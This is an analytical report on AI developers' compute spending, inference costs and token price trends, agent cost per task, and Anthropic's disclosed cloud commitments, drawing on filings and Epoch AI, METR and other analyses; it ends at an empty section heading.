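Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Its bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out to almost $40 billion a year. Josh You uses these figures to calculate the growth rate in the title of *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a rate of 3x per year.

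Both rates are consistent with the accounts. Anthropic's bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times its bill for the same months of 2025. For OpenAI, a rise from $17.2 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026 would be a 2.9-fold increase. The true increase is probably a little smaller, because the $17.2 billion excludes whatever OpenAI paid suppliers other than Microsoft.

Computation may be growing faster than spending, because chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If the prices developers pay reflect that gain, Anthropic's computing has grown by a factor of roughly 6 a year and OpenAI's by about 4.5. Short-term rentals at a premium reduce the computation developers get per dollar, which would lower these estimates.

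These totals have grown much faster than the cost of the most expensive known training run. That run cost roughly $500 million, which would equal 3% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. Either final training runs take a shrinking share of the budget, or some expensive runs are missing from the record. Expense lines don't show which is true, because companies organize them by function and period, not by model.

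### Research compute and serving

Epoch AI divided the spending of three developers by use. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-offering documents. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI had to rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news site, which said that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models and had a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue was left after the cost of delivering the product. Epoch AI counts the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion, as inference spending.

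The two estimates add up to $6.8 billion for 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's later filing. Anthropic reported $4.4 billion for the first nine months of that year, which would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, and the next quarter's bill was $3.4 billion. That increase is plausible for a company whose spending grows about fourfold a year. The revenue estimate was also close, at $4.5 billion against the $4.6 billion that Anthropic later reported. But these figures can't confirm the split between training and serving, because an error in how The Information's sources divided the money would leave the total unchanged.

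The table adds OpenAI. The 2024 row combines Denain and Wu's estimate of research compute with the audited cost of revenue, and the 2025 row uses the payments to Microsoft.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share of compute | Research compute as share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 45% |
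| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | at most $2.65 billion | at least 65% | 40% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 42% |

OpenAI's 64% research share for 2025 may be too low. OpenAI has shared part of its revenue with Microsoft under their partnership, and some of the $6.0 billion could be those payments rather than rent for chips. If the payments were a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, they would account for $2.6 billion, and the research share would rise to about 75%.

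In the 2025 figures, the research share is lower at companies that cover more of their costs with sales. Z.ai earned 9 cents for every dollar it spent, MiniMax 17 cents, OpenAI 38 cents and Anthropic 46 cents, and their research shares fall in that order. Four companies are not much evidence, but the pattern makes sense because a developer has to pay for research before it has customers, while its serving bill grows with sales. Forecasters who apply a young company's research share to a large company will assign too much of the budget to research.

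The split of Anthropic's compute spending between research and serving has probably changed since 2025. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If serving had still cost 60% of revenue, it would have cost $19.9 billion, more than the entire compute bill of $18.8 billion, so the cost of serving must have fallen as a share of revenue. If it cost 40% of revenue, or $13.3 billion, research received 29% of the compute budget. If it cost 25%, or $8.3 billion, research received 56%. The compute and infrastructure line is consistent with either figure because, as Sacra points out, it covers more than serving customers. Research compute for the nine months could therefore be anywhere from $5.5 billion to $10.5 billion.

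Final training runs use only part of research compute. Research took 60% to 64% of all compute at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. If final runs used 10% to 23% of that, the range Denain and Wu found, they would account for 6% to 15% of all compute. For Anthropic in 2025, that would be $400 million to $900 million, spread over every model it released that year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts training runs at 36% of research compute, well above Denain and Wu's range, though that figure may include runs that never led to a release.

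### Agents that work for the developer

Developers now run their own models as coding agents, which write software, start experiments and analyze results for their researchers. This use of computing doesn't fit neatly on either side of the table.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own staff, valued this use at API prices, the list prices that outside programmers pay per token. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median as close to zero in February, about $150 in June and, after a pause, about $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted curves that allow the growth rate to change at some point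 in the period, and the monthly doubling is the most recent rate.

Generating tokens to build the next model uses the same technique as serving a customer, but it is research because the tokens go into development and nobody outside the company pays for them. A forecaster who saw that half of OpenAI's chips were running inference, and concluded that half were earning money, would therefore overestimate revenue and underestimate research spending.

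List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI because they include its margin. In 2025, OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its revenue. At that ratio, $600 of tokens costs about $340 to produce, and possibly less, since the cost of revenue probably also covers many users who pay nothing. Researchers don't pay for the tokens they use, so they may use agents for work that wouldn't be worth $600 to a paying customer. List prices are a better guide when chips are scarce, because OpenAI then loses revenue by using tokens internally that it could have sold.

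Researchers' use of agents is still a small part of total compute spending. Half of the researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, so the average is at least $940. At that rate, a hypothetical 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use at least $235 million, or about 0.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If usage kept doubling every month for six more months, the annual figure would reach $15 billion at list prices, so either the growth slows soon or agents become one of the largest items in the research budget.

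The agents also create demand for other computing. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments as well as writing more code, and every experiment needs its own chips. The agents' token bill therefore excludes part of the cost of using them.

### Prices between partners

The large developers buy most of their computing from companies they have several other deals with. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, own stakes in it and sell its models to their own cloud customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly criticize Anthropic's prospectus for not disclosing how much the company pays each partner or earns through each.

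The price such partners agree on can differ from what an unrelated customer would pay. A cloud company could rent out its chips cheaply in exchange for a larger share of the model's sales. The developer's compute expense would then fall and another expense would rise, even though it was using the same chips. Money that a partner invests can also return to it as rent. OpenAI and Microsoft are in a similar position, since Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and also receives about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue.

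Uncertainty about chip rental prices can have a large effect on a forecast. If all of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 went to renting H100s, it would have covered 1.3 million of them running all year at $1.50 per chip-hour, or 650,000 at $3. Those prices are the two ends of Denain and Wu's range. The amount of computing is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, even though the audited total is exact to the nearest $100 million.

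Anthropic's compute bill also covers idle chips, because payments begin when the capacity arrives. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the prospectus doesn't disclose how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. It also doesn't report how many tokens the models processed, which outsiders could have used to estimate serving costs.

A change in Anthropic's accounting will make its future figures harder to compare with these. Until recently, it mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, on five-year terms. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like investments in equipment and spread the cost over time. Companies that lease this way usually record part of the cost as interest, outside operating expenses. The compute and infrastructure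 line could then grow more slowly than the number of chips Anthropic uses, and forecasters could mistake this for a slowdown in computing.

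## Prices and measured costs of running models

Company accounts don't show what it costs to run a model on one task, so forecasters usually start from published prices. "Cost" can mean four things. The price of a token is what a customer pays for it, and the provider's cost is what the company spends to produce it. The cost per task is roughly the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Total spending on use is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks.

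In an example with invented numbers, a newer model costs a tenth as much per token but needs 100 times as many tokens for the same kind of task, because it reasons at length and checks its work.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10 times lower |
| Provider's cost per million tokens | $5 | $0.80 | 6 times lower |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 2 million | 100 times higher |
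| Cost per task | $0.20 | $2 | 10 times higher |
| Total spending, if daily tasks rise from 1 million to 3 million | $200,000 a day | $6 million a day | 30 times higher |

A forecaster who knew only that token prices had fallen tenfold would expect the newer model to do a task for two cents, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100. Gundlach and colleagues use the same two ratios to explain why, in their data, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though token prices generally fell between 2024 and 2025.

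### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Epoch AI measured how quickly the token price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it took a well-known model's score, listed the later models that matched it for less, and fitted a trend to their prices. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend for matching GPT-4's score on this benchmark is a 40-fold fall in price each year.

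Across all the benchmarks and scores, the rate of price decline ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest rates come from short periods. For matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, Epoch AI's data covers four models released over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12. That is a factor of about 60, or more than 1,000 if the pace continues for a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines are the most recent and may not persist. The decline for GPT-4's score did slow, with the price reaching $0.13 by May 2024 and falling only one more cent in the next seven months.

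Because prices per token ignore how many tokens a model needs, Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, for GPQA Diamond, a set of competition math problems and a set of real software bugs called SWE-bench Verified. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

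log(price of the run) = a + b × performance + c × time

where c gives the yearly change in price among models that perform equally well. Their main estimates include only models that offered a better deal than earlier ones, leaving out any that an earlier model beat on both score and price.

To find out how much of the fall in prices came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues look separately at open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. The researchers treat the gap between open models and the full sample as the effect of competition on profit margins. They then remove the effect of better hardware, using an estimate that the same computation gets 30% cheaper each year.

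| Yearly fall in price | Science questions | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The last row is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress in running models. Using Epoch AI's more recent hardware figure of 49% a year would hardly change it, giving 3.1 for both benchmarks. The choice of models matters much more. Across all open models, the price of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than it should have from hardware improvements alone. The researchers think this is because developers also optimize for other goals, such as speed. The higher rates therefore apply to a buyer who always switches to the best deal.

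On the software-bug benchmark, the one closest to the work that agents do, prices fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so they may not have fallen at all. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Part of any fall in price can also come from extra spending on training. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, or by training it to imitate a larger one. A forecaster who counts the whole price decline as progress while leaving the training budget unchanged omits this extra spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which builds a forecasting model, cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Partly for this reason,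 it uses the 3.2-fold figure instead of raw price declines. That figure gets half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress, and three other measures share the rest.

The data from 2026 is less systematic. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year on average. Prices within a product class fell more slowly, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those figures understate how fast the price of a given level of performance fell, because a mid-tier model in 2026 can do far more than one from 2023.

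Newer models can also reach an old score with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a secondhand summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on university-level math in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million for the same score that December. A single cheap model can also lower the price of a given score. Willison describes a 2026 chart in which DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about $0.028 per task, while models with similar or lower scores cost ten times more.

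### What whole tasks cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports cost alongside accuracy for AI agents. Each entry pairs a model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools, and the leaderboard marks the entries with the best accuracy for their cost. It shows the accuracy and cost of each entry's best run, which makes unreliable agents look better than they are, because a customer would have to pay for the worse runs too.

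A measure that includes failures is the cost per success, which METR (2026) describes in a review of ways to measure agents:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

If an attempt costs $5 and works a quarter of the time, a success costs $20 on average. This calculation assumes that each retry is independent of the last and that recognizing a correct answer costs nothing. For many real tasks, a person has to check the result, and the calculation leaves out that person's pay.

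Even the cost of one attempt can be hard to establish. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, test a preview of its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores of 75.7% at a lower compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. At the higher setting, the model used 57 million tokens per puzzle. OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated one and revised the estimate twice.

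| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle at the higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600, based on o1-pro | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80, based on o3-pro | $4,560 |

The first price follows from Willison's note at the time that the model used 111 million tokens on 400 puzzles at the lower setting, at a cost of $6,677. After the March revision, Sherwood News reported that each puzzle might have cost up to $30,000, although the amount of computation had not changed. Anyone who used the March figure to show that AI was becoming unaffordable relied on a price more than seven times the current estimate.

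o3 cost about $26 per puzzle even on its lower setting, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5. Cheaper models soon became available for lower scores. The Decoder reported that o4-mini solved 21% of the puzzles for about five cents each, while o1-pro cost roughly $11 for a comparable result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

Cost per task is now a routine measurement. In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting it for every model on its general index, dividing the total bill for the tests by the number of tasks. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the firm's November results for coding agents.

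| Coding agent | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon matched Fable 5.2 at 44% of its cost and Opus 5.5 at 54% of its cost. Neon ran in Google's coding software and Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's, so the software may account for some of the difference.

Neon's tokens cost 25% less than those of Google's earlier Gemini 4 Carbon, but it generated about 15% more of them per task on the general index, and its cost per task was 17% lower, at $6.44. Costs on that index are harder to compare over longer periods because the tasks change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and added long office projects with thousands of source files. A rise in cost per task across that change could come from more expensive models or just from longer tasks.

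### Whether the hourly cost of agents is rising

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but METR measures what a model can do when cost hardly matters. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether the cost of those results was growing even faster. He defined an agent's hourly cost as

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

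METR measures horizons in human working time, so dividing the cost of reaching a horizon by its length gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. This hourly cost stays the same if horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple. It rises if the cost grows faster than the horizon, which makes the best agents less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

Ord couldn't use METR's total bills for this, because METR often keeps a model running long after its performance has stopped improving. He instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon each model reached at each level of spending. On each curve he marked the point with the lowest hourly cost and a saturation point, beyond which 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

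The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limits of what the models could do, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their lowest and near their limits. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

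He acknowledged that the data covered only a few models, that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, and that METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of the older and very expensive o1. These estimates matter because o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the apparent rise.

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and found no upward trend. It objected that Ord calculates hourly cost by dividing a spending cap high enough for long tasks by a shorter time horizon. METR's chart applies the same cap to every task and counts unfinished runs as failures. A model's estimated horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the cap has to be high enough to cover those tasks. GPT-5 needed a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, although its successful runs on tasks of that length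 had a median cost of $1.29.

According to the reply's calculations, agents completed tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share didn't rise from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months.

The objection to Ord's method is convincing because customers pay for the tokens a run uses, not for the cap. But the 3% figure is probably too favorable, because it comes from successful runs, and agents may succeed at the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed runs raised the cost for several reasoning models but didn't create an upward trend.

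Gundlach and colleagues' results support Ord for some kinds of problem. When they hold the price of a run fixed, about half of the improvement over time on the science questions disappears, but most of the improvement on math problems and software bugs remains.

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. Open-ended problems, where more effort keeps producing better results, may be exceptions. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon" for these problems, which is the budget at which people start to achieve more than agents for the same money.

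METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. It then ran six agents and estimated their expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant ones. The better agents were a better value than a person on a budget of a few hundred dollars, but not on a budget of $10,000.

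Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so their full cost was 3 to 10 times the token bill. METR thinks a more efficient setup would have cost less but wouldn't have changed the horizons dramatically.

None of these measurements includes the best models of late 2026, but Artificial Analysis' coding results allow a rough check. At $120 an hour, Fable 5.2's $15.47 would pay for less than eight minutes of an engineer's time, and Neon's $6.86 for about three and a half. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists questions about existing code among the tasks, and a person might answer some of those in a few minutes. Implementing a feature or fixing a bug usually takes much longer, so the agents are probably cheaper than an engineer for that work, even after several failed attempts.

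### From possible to affordable

A forecast of when AI can do a job may therefore differ from a forecast of when employers will use it for that job. If AI first achieves something at several times the human cost, and the price then falls at a steady rate, the delay is

years of delay = log(AI cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

At the higher setting, o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times what ARC Prize paid people. That gap would close in 4.2 years if prices fell fivefold each year, or in three years if they fell tenfold. Ord estimates that o3 cost $350 an hour, 2.9 times the human rate. Even if his estimates are right, the same price declines would close that gap in six to eight months.

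His argument has larger consequences if the ratio of AI cost to human cost keeps growing. Suppose that each year the ratio doubles at the frontier and the price of a fixed level of performance falls fivefold. Each year of progress then adds about five months to the delay, and affordable capability advances at 70% of the speed of the frontier. If the ratio stays constant, as the reply to Ord found, the delay doesn't grow. If the ratio is also below one, cost causes no delay, and an employer's other reasons for waiting matter more.

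A forecaster who judges cheap agents by their share of a company's budget can also greatly underestimate their contribution. Cunningham points out that when returns diminish quickly, customers stop spending early, even if the work they have bought is very valuable. At the most profitable level of spending, the ratio of spending to value equals the elasticity, which is the percentage gain in value from spending 1% more. With an elasticity of 0.2, a company that spends $1 million on agents at that level gets $5 million of value from them.

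### Why prices are a poor guide to cost

The price of using an agent can differ widely from the provider's cost of running it. An employer needs the price to choose between an agent and a person, while a forecaster needs the provider's cost to estimate how many agents a given stock of chips can run.

Providers sell the same tokens at several prices. *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from a price tracker, lists Neon at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A "flex" service costs half as much, and a priority service costs 1.8 times as much. The $6.86 coding task would cost $3.43 with flex service and $12.35 with priority service, which would almost eliminate Neon's price advantage over Opus 5.5. Many providers also give discounts for large batches of non-urgent work.

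The discount for cached text has an even larger effect on agents. At each step, an agent typically sends the model a record of everything it has done so far. The provider can save its earlier processing of that text and reuse it. Google charges $0.15 per million tokens for cached text instead of $3. If an agent calls Neon 100 times, sends an average of 50,000 tokens each time and writes 50,000 tokens in total, the task costs $15.75 at full price. If 90% of the input is cached, it costs $2.93.

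According to *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post from the builders of a price index, only about one in five of the products they track has a caching discount, and the average saving is 66%.

Cached tokens cost less to produce, so the discount on them partly reflects the provider's cost. Prices can also change because profit margins change, even if costs stay the same. In Gundlach and colleagues' math results, the price fell 2.5 times faster for the full sample than for open models, and they attribute the difference to competition. A forecaster who assumed that the provider's cost had fallen by the full 11.7-fold would greatly overestimate how many agents the same chips could run.

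Subscriptions weaken the relationship further, because customers pay a fixed fee however much they use. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, cites an estimate from analysts at SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's top plan stops making a gross profit at about 5.7% utilization, and Anthropic's at about 10%. If utilization means the share of the plan's allowance that a subscriber uses, and cost rises in proportion to it, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost OpenAI more than 17 times the fee. These are outsiders' estimates, but Anthropic did introduce metered limits for agent use in June 2026. Such limits can raise the price a heavy user pays to run an agent even while the cost of producing tokens falls.

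The provider's cost can also fall without a change in price. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced up to 5.7 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data center, so the saving per token depends mainly on what the new system costs to buy. A provider that installed it could leave its prices unchanged and keep the saving as profit.

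## Projections of future spending and what could limit them

Forecasters project AI spending by extending its recent growth, by adding up the contracts developers have signed, or by choosing a ceiling and working out when spending will reach it. The ceiling may be a share of GDP, a developer's expected revenue, or the amount investors are willing to invest.

Extending the trend has worked well over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers, the technology companies that build the largest data centers, would spend $155.1 billion on capex in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The same trend gives $770 billion for all of 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Wall Street analysts did much worse, raising their consensus forecast of AI capex for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion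 by July (The Next Web, 2026).

Analysts' forecasts differ most from the recent trend in later years. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the consensus forecast rises only from about $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. If capital expenditure kept growing at its recent 70% a year, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2030, more than five times the consensus. Both 2030 figures are hard to believe, because the analysts' January forecast for 2026 was a third below their July one, and $6.4 trillion is about a fifth of current US GDP.

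### Earlier predictions of a cost limit

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. It considered absolute limits still far away because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware of all kinds. Annual capital spending on AI is now close to that amount.

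Ryan Carey replied within two months, in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), that rising costs would end the trend in at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much anyone would spend and how quickly chips improved. Chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to offset elevenfold growth in compute, so the cost of the largest training run had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a $10 million run becomes a $1 trillion run in five and a half to seven years.

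Lohn and Musser similarly argued in a 2022 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that a single training run would cost more than the GDP of the United States by about 2026 if the trend continued. They concluded that growth would have to slow and that progress would depend more on better algorithms.

OpenAI's trend ended sooner than Carey's limit required. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers hadn't run out of money, as the most expensive known run cost around $500 million, roughly one 60,000th of American GDP. Lohn and Musser were right that elevenfold growth couldn't last, but spending on computation then grew enormously. ChatGPT came out ten months after their report, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. A spending limit can show the latest date by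 which growth must slow, but growth may slow much earlier and for another reason.

### How long the leading developers can outgrow the chip supply

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) makes the current argument for a slowdown. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025. A developer that grows faster than the world total takes a rising share of it, which can't continue indefinitely.

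Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Starting from 20%, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of operational AI computing capacity doubles in about two and a half years, reaches 84% after five, and would pass 100% after five years and seven months. The starting share is uncertain because chips take a few months to go from the factory into service. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's 1 million or more were 17% of the operational total if the delay was one quarter, and 23% if it was two. This uncertainty has little effect on the result, since starting at 15% instead of 20% delays reaching 100% by one year.

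Hyperscaler capex has been growing 1.7-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so purchases of computing power should grow about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in the world's stock of computing power slowed to that rate while the two developers kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would be using all of it in about three and a half years. Competitors also need chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including Google, Meta and xAI, used somewhat less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 45% and rose by a third each year, it would reach 100% in under three years.

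From then on, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the world's supply of computing power. For that supply to keep quadrupling each year, annual purchases would have to quadruple too. With chips improving 49% a year, capex would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 each year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than half of current American GDP.

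If capex stopped growing, the total computing power of the world's chips would still grow for years. Suppose that total has tripled in the past year, buyers keep spending the same amount each year, and no chips wear out. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the total doubles in the next year, then grows 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the two years after that.

OpenAI's plans already imply slightly slower growth. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year before that. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a typical data center, the 10 gigawatts added since 2025 would cost about $380 billion.

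### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Signed contracts are firmer evidence of future spending than a trend, and Anthropic's prospectus describes its contracts in some detail. Press reports disagree about the total because they count different contracts and use different versions of the filing. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story, drew on a confidential draft. Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and Forlini's report used the version that Anthropic made public on October 26. Rijo gives the total from the November 2 amendment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total from the November 10 amendment.

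| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases from cloud companies |
| $518 billion | KSL | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity arriving in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips |
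| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, eight days later |

Four contracts make up $389.9 billion of the $475 billion, and smaller cloud companies account for the rest. Anthropic had promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. The $750 billion figure matches the sum of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion in rent for equipment in data centers that Anthropic is setting up with partners, and the top of the $125–150 billion estimate for additional capacity on Google's TPU chips.

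The November totals are higher but still exclude the estimated TPU payments, because those depend on how much capacity arrives and at what price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts these payments at $150 billion to $175 billion. Including them would bring Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion.

About a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments is not firm. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), citing capefearadvisors, reports that $213.8 billion is in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) attributes the same figure to the filing.

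The SpaceXAI contracts probably make up more than half of that quarter. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay no more than about $22 billion from December on, instead of most of the $120.5 billion. If SpaceXAI gave notice, Anthropic could lose capacity it still wants.

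Anthropic's three large cloud contracts are much harder to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts their combined minimum at $276.2 billion, including Google's, which rose to $121.3 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. But it pays as the suppliers deliver, so construction delays would postpone the spending.

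For a forecast, the payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion, including that amount, by the end of 2030. Nearly all of its remaining commitments fall between 2031 and 2045. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from the third quarter's level, it would spend about $100 billion in those first 12 months, and signed contracts cover about 70% of that. Spending on the same trend would be about $400 billion the following year, while the contracts average $117 billion a year from then through the end of 2030. Anthropic usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would not yet have signed most of its contracts for 2028 and later, and the gap is not evidence that it expects to stop growing.

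Revenue could still limit spending. The $451.6 billion works out to $106 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. To keep earning $1.72 to $2.08 per dollar of compute, as it did in the middle two quarters of 2026, Anthropic would need average revenue of $183 billion to $221 billion a year, about three times the current rate. Kahn notes that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, 4% of what Anthropic owes the three cloud companies.

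Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it still follows that rule, it thinks revenue will very probably be enough to pay for that capacity. Outsiders can't check the forecast used to calculate the percentile.

### Whether investors will supply the money

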